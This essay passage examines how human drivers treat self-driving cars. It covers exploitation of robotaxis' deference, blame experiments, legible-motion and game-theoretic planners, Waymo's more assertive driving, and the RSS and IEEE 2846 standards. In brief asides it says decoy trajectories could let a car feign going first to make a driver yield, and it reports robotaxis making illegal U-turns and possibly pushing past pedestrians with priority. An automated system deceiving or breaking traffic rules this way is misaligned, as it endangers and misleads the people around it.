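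In one crash in the Understanding AI review, an SUV cut off a Waymo, which stopped, and then the SUV rammed it, apparently on purpose. This combined exploitation with aggression. No other crash in the review looked intentional, but the review covered only serious crashes, so it would miss slashed tyres and drivers who cut in without hitting anything.

Researchers also can't easily tell whether someone cut in front of a Waymo because it had no driver, since that person might have cut in front of a human driver too. To find out, they would have to compare how drivers treat self-driving and human-driven cars that move in the same way at the same merge.

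A Los Angeles Times columnist was riding in a Waymo in Venice Beach at rush hour when it nudged into bumper-to-bumper traffic to turn left. Human drivers gave the car nasty looks, and she was the only person in it to receive them. She called the maneuver "a real jerk move" but didn't consider it her fault. Waymo had announced in late 2025 that it was making its cars more assertive, so other drivers can no longer assume that a Waymo will always wait.

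Those nasty looks would have had some effect on a human driver, but they can't embarrass software. An angry driver might complain to the company, but that is slower and less satisfying than honking.

Complaining doesn't always work either. The same column reports that in June 2026 a woman in Santa Monica filmed boys hanging out of the windows of a moving Waymo and asked customer service to shut the car down remotely. The car did not stop, but Waymo later suspended the accounts involved. She could have shouted to a human driver at the next light. Nearby residents have also complained about the cars beeping around the clock at charging stations, and the dispute has led to lawsuits between the city and Waymo. The column is anecdotal, but in each case people had to go through a company or a court over something they might have raised directly with a driver.

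### Who gets the blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame between a driver and an automated system that share control of a car. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on blame and on how much it had caused the death. In some versions the software drove while a person monitored it, and in others the person drove while the software was ready to intervene.

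When only one party made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that party. In the first study, which had 786 participants, they rated the party that erred about 64 points higher on blame than the other party, and whether the person or the machine had erred made no reliable difference. When the one driving failed to swerve away from the pedestrian and the other failed to intervene, participants rated the person about 17 points higher on blame than the machine.

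Participants seem to have blamed the software less when a human shared the blame. In the second study, they gave it a score of 76 when it was driving alone and 60 when a human monitor had also failed to act, although the software had made the same mistake in both cases.

The gap was much smaller in the study that best represents the public. Awad and Levine gave a national sample of 2,000 Americans the story as a realistic newspaper article, and the person scored only 2.6 points higher than the machine. In an earlier sample of 375 people who read similar articles, the gap was nearly 11 points. People may therefore be slightly more inclined to blame the human, but 2.6 points is a weak basis for predicting jury decisions. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports the opposite result for partly automated cars, so even the direction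 of the gap may depend on how researchers describe the crash.

These studies are most relevant to Level 2 and Level 3 cars, where a person sits at the wheel and may have to take over. A robotaxi has no driver to share the blame, and the results for fully automated cars look less favourable to the machine.

The psychologist Julian De Freitas and his colleagues studied accidents in which the self-driving car was not at fault. Participants noticed that the person inside had not been in control and readily imagined him driving. They assumed he would have done more to avoid the accident, even though he hadn't caused it, and concluded that the technology had prevented him from protecting himself. They therefore held the self-driving car's maker more liable than either the driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. People who distrusted self-driving cars were more likely to reason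 this way.

If Ben runs a red light and hits a robotaxi, some people will ask why the robotaxi did not get out of the way. They would be less likely to ask this about Anna in the same position. A human driver usually only has to show that she drove reasonably, but these participants seem to have wanted the machine to match an imagined person who reacts well in an emergency.

Legal training doesn't appear to remove the difference. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested more than 900 trial judges, who assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human driver for an identical accident and treated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving car had caused them. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, another set of randomised experiments, registered in December 2025, could show whether attitudes have changed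 now that some people see robotaxis every day.

On this evidence, people generally hold a driverless car to a higher standard than a human driver. They also apply a different kind of standard, one that depends on what they imagine a human would have done, and this can work in the car's favor. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, causing no serious injury, a Los Angeles Times columnist found that parents were not outraged. They seemed to accept that a human driver probably couldn't have braked as quickly.

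The reaction was much bigger in October 2025, when a Waymo ran over and killed KitKat, a cat who lived in a San Francisco neighbourhood shop. Residents built a street altar, and a county supervisor held a rally and called for counties to take over regulating self-driving cars. Human drivers kill many cats, but those deaths don't lead to calls to change who regulates drivers. Part of the reason for the difference may be that a human driver who had stopped might have looked under the car before driving off.

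### From weak reciprocity to unsafe roads

When drivers refuse to let a self-driving car in, it usually waits, so people's reluctance to cooperate with machines is more likely to cause delays than danger. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the 2021 study's senior author, warns that if no one lets self-driving cars join the traffic, they will create their own jams at the side of the road.

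Even that requires much less cooperation than the experiments found. Suppose that drivers let cars out of a side street as often as second players shared in the American Trust game, and that each decides independently. A human driver would wait for an average of

1/0.75 − 1 ≈ 0.3 cars to pass,

and a self-driving car for

1/0.34 − 1 ≈ 1.9 cars.

At three seconds per car, the self-driving car loses about five seconds more, or only about one second more with the rates from the game of chicken. Real drivers won't match these rates exactly, but the gap in the games suggests an annoying delay rather than gridlock. The delay would become serious if drivers almost never gave way, which is more likely where they are certain the car will always wait.

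For weak reciprocity to cause crashes, drivers would have to recognise the self-driving car, or assume that any car might be one, and cut in so late that it had to brake hard. Either the car or the driver behind it would then have to fail to stop in time. Total crashes would rise only if these crashes outnumbered the ones that self-driving cars prevent.

Waymo's record so far gives little sign that drivers turn across its cars' paths or pull out in front of them because they expect them to give way. If drivers did this, it should show up in crashes. In the Understanding AI review, three of the 78 serious crashes involved a car turning left across a Waymo's path, and in three more a car or bicycle hit the side of a Waymo at an intersection. Some of those people may not have seen the Waymo. Waymo's large reduction in injury crashes at intersections is also evidence against the idea.

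The harm would more plausibly appear in rear-end collisions. If Ben cuts in and the robotaxi brakes in time, he drives away unharmed, but the driver behind the robotaxi may not stop in time. The crash report would then describe a human driver hitting a robotaxi from behind, and might not mention Ben. Waymo has made far less progress on these crashes than on others, but the published accounts do not show whether any of them began with someone taking advantage of the car.

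## Programming a car to meet drivers' expectations

A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi is guessing what it will do next. Engineers decide how the robotaxi moves, which affects how well the driver can guess. They can also write software that estimates how the driver will respond, or train the software on records of what people do.

### Movements that reveal a goal

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching parked vehicles on its side of the street while Ben comes the other way. He doesn't know whether it will yield or go, so he watches how it moves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the confidence he should have:

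P(yield | movement) = P(movement | yield) × P(yield) ÷ P(movement).

The likelihood P(movement | yield) measures how well the movement fits a car that is going to yield. If Ben initially considers "yield" and "go" equally likely, those starting probabilities cancel and only the likelihoods matter. The likelihoods below are invented relative scores, so they need not add up to 1.

Say the car slows gently. That scores 0.5 for yielding but also 0.4 for going, because people ease off at a narrow gap even when they mean to drive through it. Ben's estimate that the car will yield is

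0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 56 per cent,

which is hardly better than tossing a coin. If the car slows early and firmly, the scores might be 0.6 and 0.1, and his estimate becomes

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86 per cent.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the score for going, because early, firm slowing is much rarer than gentle slowing in a car that goes first, but only slightly more typical of a car that yields. Human drivers do something similar when they brake harder than necessary for a pedestrian and stop well short of the crossing.

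In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) used this kind of inference to plan how robots move. A movement is legible if an observer can infer its goal quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), on robots in hallways, expresses the difference in terms of Bayes' rule, with legible motion maximising P(goal | movement) and predictable motion maximising P(movement | goal).

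Early, firm slowing does better on both measures, but the two measures can conflict. Suppose the car brakes so early that few yielding drivers would do the same (a score of 0.2) and drivers who mean to go almost never would (0.01). Ben's estimate that the car is yielding rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.21, or 95 per cent, although the movement is less predictable than before. According to *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), this works because an unexpected movement makes the observer look for an explanation, and the true goal provides one.

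To find the likelihoods, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives every path a penalty and assumes that people expect paths with low penalties. For each possible goal, the program adds the penalty for the movement so far to the lowest possible penalty for finishing the trip, then compares the total with the lowest possible penalty for the whole trip. The difference measures how wasteful the movement would be if that were the goal, and the goal's likelihood falls exponentially as the difference grows. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the movement, with extra weight on the early part. The program starts with the lowest-penalty path and gradually alters it to raise the score. When a robot reaches for one of two objects, the resulting path swings away from the other object, although the program has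 no explicit instruction to exaggerate.

Dragan and Srinivasa showed videos of such movements to people recruited online, who stopped each video once they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, a real but small difference. Random guessing would have earned 2.5. Viewers also found the path meant to be predictable closer to what they expected when a dot or a person made it, but not when a two-armed robot did. The researchers then asked five people how they thought the robot would reach for the object and got five different answers.

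Drivers' expectations can differ even for cars, which should be an easier case because everyone knows roughly how they move. Someone who has read that robotaxis are timid will expect different braking from someone who was nearly cut off by one.

### When exaggeration looks like a fault

Dragan and Srinivasa also tested how far a robot can exaggerate its movement, using 297 people and seven versions of a path. Legibility improved at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people who saw only the first half of the movement, the most exaggerated version left viewers less confident than a moderate one and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object. To prevent this, Dragan and Srinivasa limited how inefficient, and so how unexpected, a path could become.

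The same thing could easily happen on a street. Suppose Ben initially thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the car is faulty, and splits the rest evenly between "yield" and "go". The car then stops 60 metres before the gap. The likelihood of that stop is 0.01 if the car is yielding, 0.0005 if it is going and 0.3 if it is faulty. A calculation with only the two goals would put "yield" at 95 per cent. Including the possibility of a fault lowers "yield" to 44 per cent and puts the fault at 54. Anyone who has seen a robotaxi stall for no reason will start with a higher chance of a fault, so the car can exaggerate its movements less before that person thinks it is faulty.

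Several people may be watching the car at once. Early, firm braking helps Ben, but the driver behind may not be able to see him, so to her it is another stop for no visible reason. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* covers planning for multiple observers, which is closer to the situation on a real street. It also describes how to generate paths that head for a decoy goal before turning towards the true one. A car could use the same mathematics to pretend to go first so that Ben held back.

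According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), engineers originally designed the cost functions by hand, but newer programs learn from data what makes a movement legible, and some can produce any requested degree of legibility. The experiments described here involved robot arms, dots and hallway robots, so they do not show how much legible motion would help in traffic.

The car can also use Bayes' rule to predict what Ben will do. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates whether another driver intends to yield or pass. It sorts each measurement of his driving into an interval, takes the probability of that interval for drivers who yield and for drivers who pass, and multiplies the probabilities for each intention. This treats the measurements as independent. If his speed and his braking each favour yielding by 3 to 1, the program gets 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. But if both largely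 reflect the same press of the pedal, the true figure may be closer to 75 per cent.

### Planning for the other driver's response

A car that predicts where everyone will be and then keeps out of the way can wait a long time in heavy traffic. The gap it needs may not open until it starts to move over and another driver makes room. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues built a planner that takes this response into account.

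For each movement the car could make, the planner predicts how the human driver would respond. It models the driver as choosing the action with the highest reward, which is a weighted sum of features of the situation. The planner then scores how the car's movement and the driver's response together would turn out for the car, and picks the movement with the best score. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of the same research, describes this as a game with a leader and a follower, in which the researchers build the model of the follower by imitation learning.

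In one of Sadigh and colleagues' scenarios, the car merges ahead of a person because it predicts that she will brake. In another, it backs up slightly at a four-way stop because it predicts that she will then go. Backing up is a clever way to tell someone to go, though some drivers would wonder what the car was doing. In a later version, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues' *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), the car also chooses movements to learn about the driver. For example, it could edge towards her lane to find out whether she will make room.

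The method depends heavily on the model of the driver. A driver looking at her phone won't brake, however sensible braking would be. The car also leads only if the driver agrees to follow. If she thinks she is leading too, she will keep going, and the car and the driver are back in the game of chicken.

*A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Rahal and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that treats neither vehicle as the leader. It looks for a pair of plans, one for each vehicle, that form a Nash equilibrium, and scores each plan on a combination of safety, jerkiness and travel time. The equilibrium is "generalised" because the vehicles share constraints, so one vehicle's choice of path through the junction can rule out paths for the other.

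To judge a pair of plans, the planner adds up the most each vehicle could gain by switching plans. The total is zero at an equilibrium. In the table for the narrowing, "both wait" scores 20, because each driver would save 10 by going. "Both go" scores 1,992, because each would save 996 by waiting. The two outcomes in which one driver goes and the other waits score zero.

The measure rules out the bad outcomes but gives no basis for choosing between the good ones. The car could settle on the equilibrium in which it goes first while Ben settles on the one in which he does. Something else has to break the tie, such as a lead, a local habit or the imagined agreement of virtual bargaining.

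The program searches with a swarm of candidate pairs that move through the possible plans. Each pair moves towards the best pair it has found and the best that any has found. The program compares each pair with a random sample of alternatives. With the largest grid of plans, the search took an average of 49 milliseconds, which is fast enough for driving. Sampling makes the search faster, but it also means that a score of zero shows only that no alternative in the sample was better.

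Naidja and colleagues tried the planner on a closed track in Versailles, where an automated Renault Zoé and a human-driven car both had to turn left at a junction with no signals. In one run, the planner predicted that the other car would clear the junction first. The Zoé crept forward without stopping, at about 2 metres per second, and crossed about a second after the other car had left the shared area. In the other run, the human driver was still far away, so the Zoé went first.

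Both runs went smoothly, but it was fairly clear each time who should go first, so they did not test what happens when two drivers have an equal claim. The paper calls the trajectories "humanlike" but does not report asking any drivers what they thought of them. The method also handles only two vehicles for now, and the search gets much harder with each added vehicle.

### How much weight to give another driver's time

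Naidja's planner gives the car and the human driver the same kinds of cost, but each minimises its own. Real drivers often give something up for each other. Psychologists measure this with social value orientation, an angle that describes how much weight someone gives to another person's gain. A car with angle φ would choose the action that maximises

cos φ × its own gain + sin φ × the other driver's gain.

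At 0° it cares only about itself, at 45° it weighs both equally, and at 90° it cares only about the other driver. Suppose that letting someone merge costs the car 2 seconds and saves her 6. Letting her in is worthwhile if

−2 cos φ + 6 sin φ > 0, so tan φ > 1/3,

which means any angle above about 18°. A car would not have to be very generous to let her in.

*Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting et al., 2019) proposes that a self-driving car estimate how selfish or cooperative other drivers are from the way they drive, and express this as an angle. The angle is low for a driver who closes a gap and higher for a driver who eases off. The car uses these estimates to predict who will let it in.

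Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow*, object to labelling drivers altruistic or egoistic in this way, since someone who drives selfishly today may be dealing with an emergency. The objection is fair as a moral point, but a merging car needs to predict what the driver will do. A low angle helps with that even if he is rushing to hospital. It becomes misleading if anyone treats it as a fact about his character or expects it to apply to him tomorrow.

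Wang and colleagues instead score how far the car's driving intrudes on space where others have the right of way. In simulation, their planner increased the car's smallest time gap to other vehicles by 41.8 per cent and its average speed by 2.5 per cent, and the car accelerated and swerved less. These results are good for comfort and spacing, but they don't show whether human drivers would find the car considerate, because none took part.

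A bigger problem with the angle is that a road usually has more than one other driver. Suppose one car is waiting behind the self-driving car and also loses 2 seconds when the self-driving car lets someone merge. The total gain to others falls from 6 seconds to 4, and the required angle rises to about 27°. With two cars behind, it is 45°. With three, the others gain nothing overall, so no angle makes it worthwhile to let her in. Yet at a zipper merge it is still her turn however many cars are queuing, and the formula ignores this because it only adds up seconds.

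More generosity is not always better for traffic, either. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* (2023) compared courtesy strategies, including two called egoism and altruism. In moderate and heavy traffic, egoism kept traffic flowing better and shared delays more fairly than altruism at the same level of courtesy, but it was less safe. Both strategies worked better when the level of courtesy was uniform than when it varied around the same average. This is mildly encouraging for robotaxis, since a company can give its whole fleet the same setting.

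### Learning the unwritten rules from people

If engineers can't write down all the customs, they might be able to extract them from data. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, tried this with a simple computer game. Ninety-six people played in groups of three. Each trial lasted about six seconds and paired two of them, one controlling a pedestrian and the other a vehicle on crossing paths. They pressed keys to speed up or slow down and did not know whom they were playing against.

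Each player started with 50 points and lost some for every change of speed. Whoever crossed first got another 50. A collision reset both scores to zero, then took 100 points from the vehicle player and 150 from the pedestrian player. The researchers sorted the resulting 3,456 encounters by the pair's combined score and found three principles that distinguished the high-scoring ones.

The first is that the outcome becomes clear early. The researchers trained a network to estimate the probabilities of "pedestrian first", "vehicle first" and "collision" at each moment, and measured uncertainty as

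−Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

This measure of uncertainty is zero when one outcome is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. It fell quickly in the best encounters but stayed high until late in those that ended in collisions. It reflects whether an onlooker could tell how the whole encounter will end, whereas legibility concerns one party's goal.

The players' values also have to complement each other. Yang and colleagues calculated each player's social value orientation from moment to moment and added the two angles. The sum was below 90° when both players raced and above 90° when both held back. In good encounters it settled near 90°, with one player claiming the crossing and the other giving way. Two very considerate players could therefore do as badly as two selfish ones, as when courteous drivers keep waving each other through.

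The third principle is to recognise who has the advantage. A player who started closer or faster usually went first, much like the driver with a slight lead in the merging experiment.

The researchers then tested five large language models by letting each take over one player for two seconds at 6,924 points in the recorded games. Given only a description of the task, most models were more likely to collide than the human players. Telling a model to put safety first reduced collisions but made it too timid. Adding the three principles lowered most models' predicted risk of collision below the human level, usually without making them much less likely to cross first.

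Language models respond too slowly to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When paired with people, the program that used the three principles earned a combined score nearly four times that of the program without them and 43 per cent above that of human pairs. Its human partners also scored higher than the partners of any other program.

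The fourfold gain overstates the improvement because the basic program was so poor. The program designed only to avoid risk came within 12 per cent of the best one, so it also beat human pairs by about 28 per cent. A crash leaves a pair 400 points worse off than the best possible outcome, so any program that rarely crashes will do well. The principles clearly helped, but ordinary caution accounts for much of the advantage over people.

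It is also debatable whether these are norms. The researchers selected encounters by points and did not ask anyone what was fair or rude. Some of what they found looks more like power. When both started from equal positions, the vehicle was more likely to go first, which the researchers link to the pedestrian's larger penalty for a crash. The heavy lorry at the narrowing had the same kind of advantage. A real car that had learned to use this advantage might push through in front of pedestrians because they have more to lose, even where pedestrians have legal priority.

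### Copying human driving

Companies have far more data on real driving than on keyboard games, so the obvious approach is to copy it through behaviour cloning. For a program π and *N* recorded pairs of a situation *s* and a human action *a*, the quantity to minimise is

(1/*N*) Σ ℓ(π(*s*), *a*),

where ℓ is the error on each pair. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish two ways of running the result. In an open-loop test, the program plans a path once from a recorded situation. In a closed-loop test, it acts, observes what happens and acts again, as it must on a road.

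A program that does well in the first test can still do badly in the second. If it drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, it may drift further, because careful drivers rarely get into that position and so provide few examples of how to recover. Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they trained programs to imitate their human players. None of these programs did as well as the one that used the three principles. The one trained only on the best encounters did worse than those also trained on mediocre encounters, probably because its examples included no recoveries from a bad start.

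Copying human drivers should still make a car easier to predict, because its program learns many habits that engineers would not think to write down. Waymo (2023) credited machine learning with making its driving "smooth and human-like". But the program also learns bad habits, so someone has to decide which ones to keep.

### Conventions that only machines share

In self-play, copies of a program drive among one another in simulation and improve by trial and error. They can practise far more than any human driver and learn to recover from many kinds of trouble. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a program on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human driving data. It outperformed earlier programs on three standard benchmarks, including tests on recorded traffic.

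That is strong evidence that self-play can teach a program to drive competently, but much weaker evidence that it can teach human drivers' conventions. Training rewards the copies for coordinating with each other, so any convention that lets them do so will survive. At a narrowing, they might learn that the slower car goes first, which would work every time two copies met. But if one of them met Ben, it might slow down to claim the gap, and he would think it was giving way.

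Tests on recorded traffic can easily miss this kind of mistake, because recorded drivers don't react to the car. Physics and the shape of the road should keep most self-taught driving close to human driving, because there are few good ways to go round a bend. The danger arises in situations where several solutions work equally well and people have settled on one.

When Yang and colleagues paired each program with a copy of itself, the ones that ignored who had the advantage scored lower. Two identical programs need some difference between their situations to break the tie over which should go. The researchers supplied a difference that people use too, but a program left to find its own might choose one that nobody else would notice.

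One remedy combines self-play with imitation. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) penalise the program for departing from what a model of human driving would do. The program can then learn from its own crashes while staying close to human habits. If the penalty is too small, private conventions can return, and if it is too large, the program inherits the weaknesses of the human driving data.

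### Waymo becomes more assertive

The largest known attempt to change how a self-driving car negotiates took place on public streets. By June 2025, people in San Francisco had noticed that Waymo's cars had become less deferential. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes a San Francisco Chronicle ride-along with William Riggs, an engineering professor who had been tracking the changes. For example, a Waymo would start moving when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the crosswalk, instead of waiting until the road was empty.

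*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, gives more examples. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting for its own turn. Two Waymos changed lanes at the same moment in a tunnel where the driver behind them had never seen anyone change lanes. Police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo for an illegal U-turn.

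Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they shouldn't obstruct traffic either, so people go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

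electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) goes too far in saying that Waymo has confirmed the reported behaviour, which includes illegal U-turns and rolling through stop signs. Ludwick confirmed the general aim but would not discuss particular incidents, and Waymo says its cars are designed to come to a full stop.

Waymo's reasoning fits the game of chicken, in which pushing through is worthwhile only against a car that is almost certain to wait. If Ben thinks the car at the narrowing will wait 95 per cent of the time, his average loss is 50 if he pushes through and just under 10 if he waits. So self-driving cars could stop drivers taking advantage even if they insist on their turn only occasionally. But Ben may also know that a Waymo will brake rather than hit him. The car's claim to go first works only if it is clear while he still has time to give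 way.

There is little evidence of the change's effects. One regular passenger told Bindley that she now takes Waymos downtown, which she used to avoid doing because they got stuck. A pedestrian was startled when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Bindley also reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 100 million miles, but its cars probably drove most of those miles before the change.

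The 95 per cent reduction that Waymo calculated up to June 2026 is slightly more useful, because it covers many more miles since the change. If assertive driving had caused many serious crashes, the figure should have got worse. But such crashes are rare, and Waymo was also changing its software in other ways and moving into new cities. Nor can a total like this show whether people now cut in less often, which would take counts from the same junctions before and after an update.

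The update also made obsolete some of what drivers and pedestrians in San Francisco had learned over years of getting used to a car that always let them go first. Human driving habits change slowly and unevenly, but a company can change every car in its fleet within weeks, and people outside the cars aren't notified. The man at the crosswalk realized the car's behavior had changed only after it had started to move.

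## Standards for what other drivers may expect

If a published standard set out what every self-driving car must do and what it may assume about human drivers, what drivers learn about these cars would stay true for longer. Engineers, lawyers and regulators have all tried to write such standards. Most of their work is about keeping cars from hitting people, and rules for that are much easier to write than rules for whose turn it is to go.

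### A formula for the gap in front

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed the best-known standard, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They worked at Mobileye, Intel's driver-assistance company, and wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. From the human rate of about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, they estimated that a company would need 30 million miles to show that its cars were no worse than human drivers, and 30 billion to show that they were a thousand times better. Waymo has now driven nine times the first distance but less than a hundredth of the second. By the same argument, Waymo would also have to start counting again each time it changed its planning software.

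RSS starts from the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when doing something that could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this duty into five rules. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way unless others give it to them. They should also be careful where they can't see far, and avoid an accident whenever they can do so without causing another.

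The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap. It assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind takes a moment to respond, may be speeding up in the meantime, and then brakes less hard:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² ÷ (2*b*) − *u*² ÷ (2*B*).

Here *d* is the safe gap, *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond and accelerates at no more than *a* during that time. It then brakes at no less than *b*, while the car in front brakes at no more than *B*. If the formula gives a negative value, the safe gap is zero.

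Suppose both cars are doing 15 metres per second, or 34 mph. The car behind takes 1 second to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s². The car in front may brake at up to 8 m/s². The gap must be

15 + 1 + 36.1 − 14.1 ≈ 38 metres,

which takes about 2.5 seconds to cover. The first two terms are the distance the car behind travels before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

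If the gap becomes too small, the car behind may take its response time before braking, but must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off until the gap is safe. A car that follows these rules therefore cannot hit the car in front, however many times the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of this, made with theorem-proving software, for cars following one another.

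The proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than *B*, and the driver behind can't know exactly how hard that car can brake. Assuming that it could stop instantly would raise the required gap to 52 metres. A self-driving car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs only 15 metres, but the driver behind it then has to brake that hard too. Someone has to choose these numbers before the formula can be used, and the formula doesn't determine which values are reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose them, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

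### What other drivers do with the gap

Human drivers tend to leave less than 38 metres at that speed. Britain's Highway Code recommends a gap of at least two seconds in faster traffic on dry roads, and many people ignore it. A busy freeway lane can carry about 2,000 cars an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. Each car takes about 0.2 seconds to pass, so the gaps average roughly 1.6 seconds.

To a driver in the next lane, a 38-metre gap can look like enough room to move into. If she moves her 4.5-metre car into the middle of it, she leaves nearly 17 metres, or 1.1 seconds, on either side. Under the following-distance rule alone, the self-driving car would have one second to respond and would then have to brake at 4 m/s², harder than people usually brake for a red light. The driver behind might see no reason for the braking, and once the gap had opened again, someone else could move into it.

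Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) prohibits reckless cut-ins, but a driver who leaves a one-second gap on a road where everyone does so won't think she has been reckless. The RSS formula classifies that gap as dangerous, even though it is ordinary driving on that road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses people and blocks traffic, and they hold that a careful driver can sometimes make others adjust. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as permitting assertive driving and forbidding aggressive driving, and calls the distinction social because it depends on what a particular society accepts. RSS, though, has to account for what a society accepts mainly through the choice of numerical values.

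RSS comes closest to a custom in its formula for cars driving towards each other. To pass the parked vehicles, Anna has to use Ben's lane, and the formula requires the driver on the wrong side to brake harder. Suppose both are doing 10 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before. If Anna must brake at 4 m/s² and Ben at only 2 m/s², the distance between them must be at least

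(11 + 18) + (11 + 36) = 76 metres.

Anna has to be able to stop within 29 of those metres, while Ben gets 47. That fits most drivers' sense that she should do more to avoid a collision. But if they both stop with room to spare, the formula doesn't determine who should go first.

### Agreeing on what is foreseeable

IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published standard 2846 in April 2022. It covers a set of common situations, such as following another vehicle, passing a pedestrian near a crosswalk and negotiating a junction, and lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must at least consider in each. For example, a car following another has to allow for the vehicle ahead braking at up to some maximum rate, and a car at a junction has to allow for people who ignore the right of way or give it up.

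IEEE (2022), an overview by the working group, defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition doesn't set specific values, such as the pedestrian speed a car should allow for. A companion review of research includes average walking speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second on crosswalks and a maximum of 12.4 for someone running, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed. A car has to allow for more than the average walking speed to avoid hitting a child chasing a ball, but it would hardly move if it allowed for a sprinter at every kerb.

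By 2022, regulators had settled very few of these assumptions, and the overview identifies only two. Germany allowed self-driving cars to assume that vehicles in front brake no harder than 10 m/s², which would raise the 38-metre gap to 41 metres. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treated any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency. IEEE has since published guidance on choosing and checking the values, but has not set a pass/fail threshold.

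The assumptions concern speed, acceleration, direction and response time, so they describe what Ben's car might do, not what he thinks he is owed. A developer who follows the standard at a junction in Pittsburgh should allow for an oncoming driver who turns left as the light changes. The standard doesn't cover whether a considerate car would let her turn. The overview lists regional differences in behaviour among the things a safety model can support, but doesn't specify any.

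IEEE's *WG*, the working group's page, also states that the standard excludes errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. Those exclusions matter, since Waymo's cars drove past cones and school buses largely because of such errors.

### Waymo's reference driver

Another way to judge a self-driving car is to compare it with a simulated human driver in the same situation. Waymo (2026) uses its latest simulated driver, the Reference Driver (ReD), as a "careful and competent" benchmark for how well its cars avoid collisions. The company's previous model mainly estimated when an attentive driver would react, while ReD also simulates whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both.

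*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology, simulates how people avoid crashes. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so that what they observe stays close to what they expect and prefer. Just as a fish prefers to be in water, the simulated driver prefers to be at her usual speed, in her own lane and at a safe distance from other cars, without having to brake or steer sharply.

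Every 0.2 seconds, the model imagines many possible futures for the other vehicle and works out how its current plan would turn out. The worse the expected result, the more "surprise" it records. The surprise builds up as

new total = old total + λ × surprise,

where λ sets how fast the total grows. When the total reaches 1, the model drops its plan and searches for a better one. If each step adds 0.1, that takes ten steps, or 2 seconds. If a sudden threat adds 0.5, it takes only 0.4 seconds. People likewise respond faster to more urgent threats.

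The model chooses the new plan by minimising "expected free energy". A plan scores well if it is expected to lead to observations the driver prefers or to reveal something useful about what will happen next. The second criterion made almost no difference in these tests, because a driver could do little to find out more in time.

One component of the model accounts for shared expectations by giving more weight to predictions in which another driver follows norms, such as staying in her lane or giving way. Once she starts to break a norm, the model stops relying on that norm and allows for anything her car could physically do.

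Schumann and colleagues tested the model without this trust. At a junction where another car failed to give way, the model reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash. But in ordinary traffic it became unrealistically cautious, because it had to plan for everything nearby cars could do. Trusting other drivers makes normal driving possible, but it also means reacting late to the few who don't behave as expected.

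### How well the reference driver matches people

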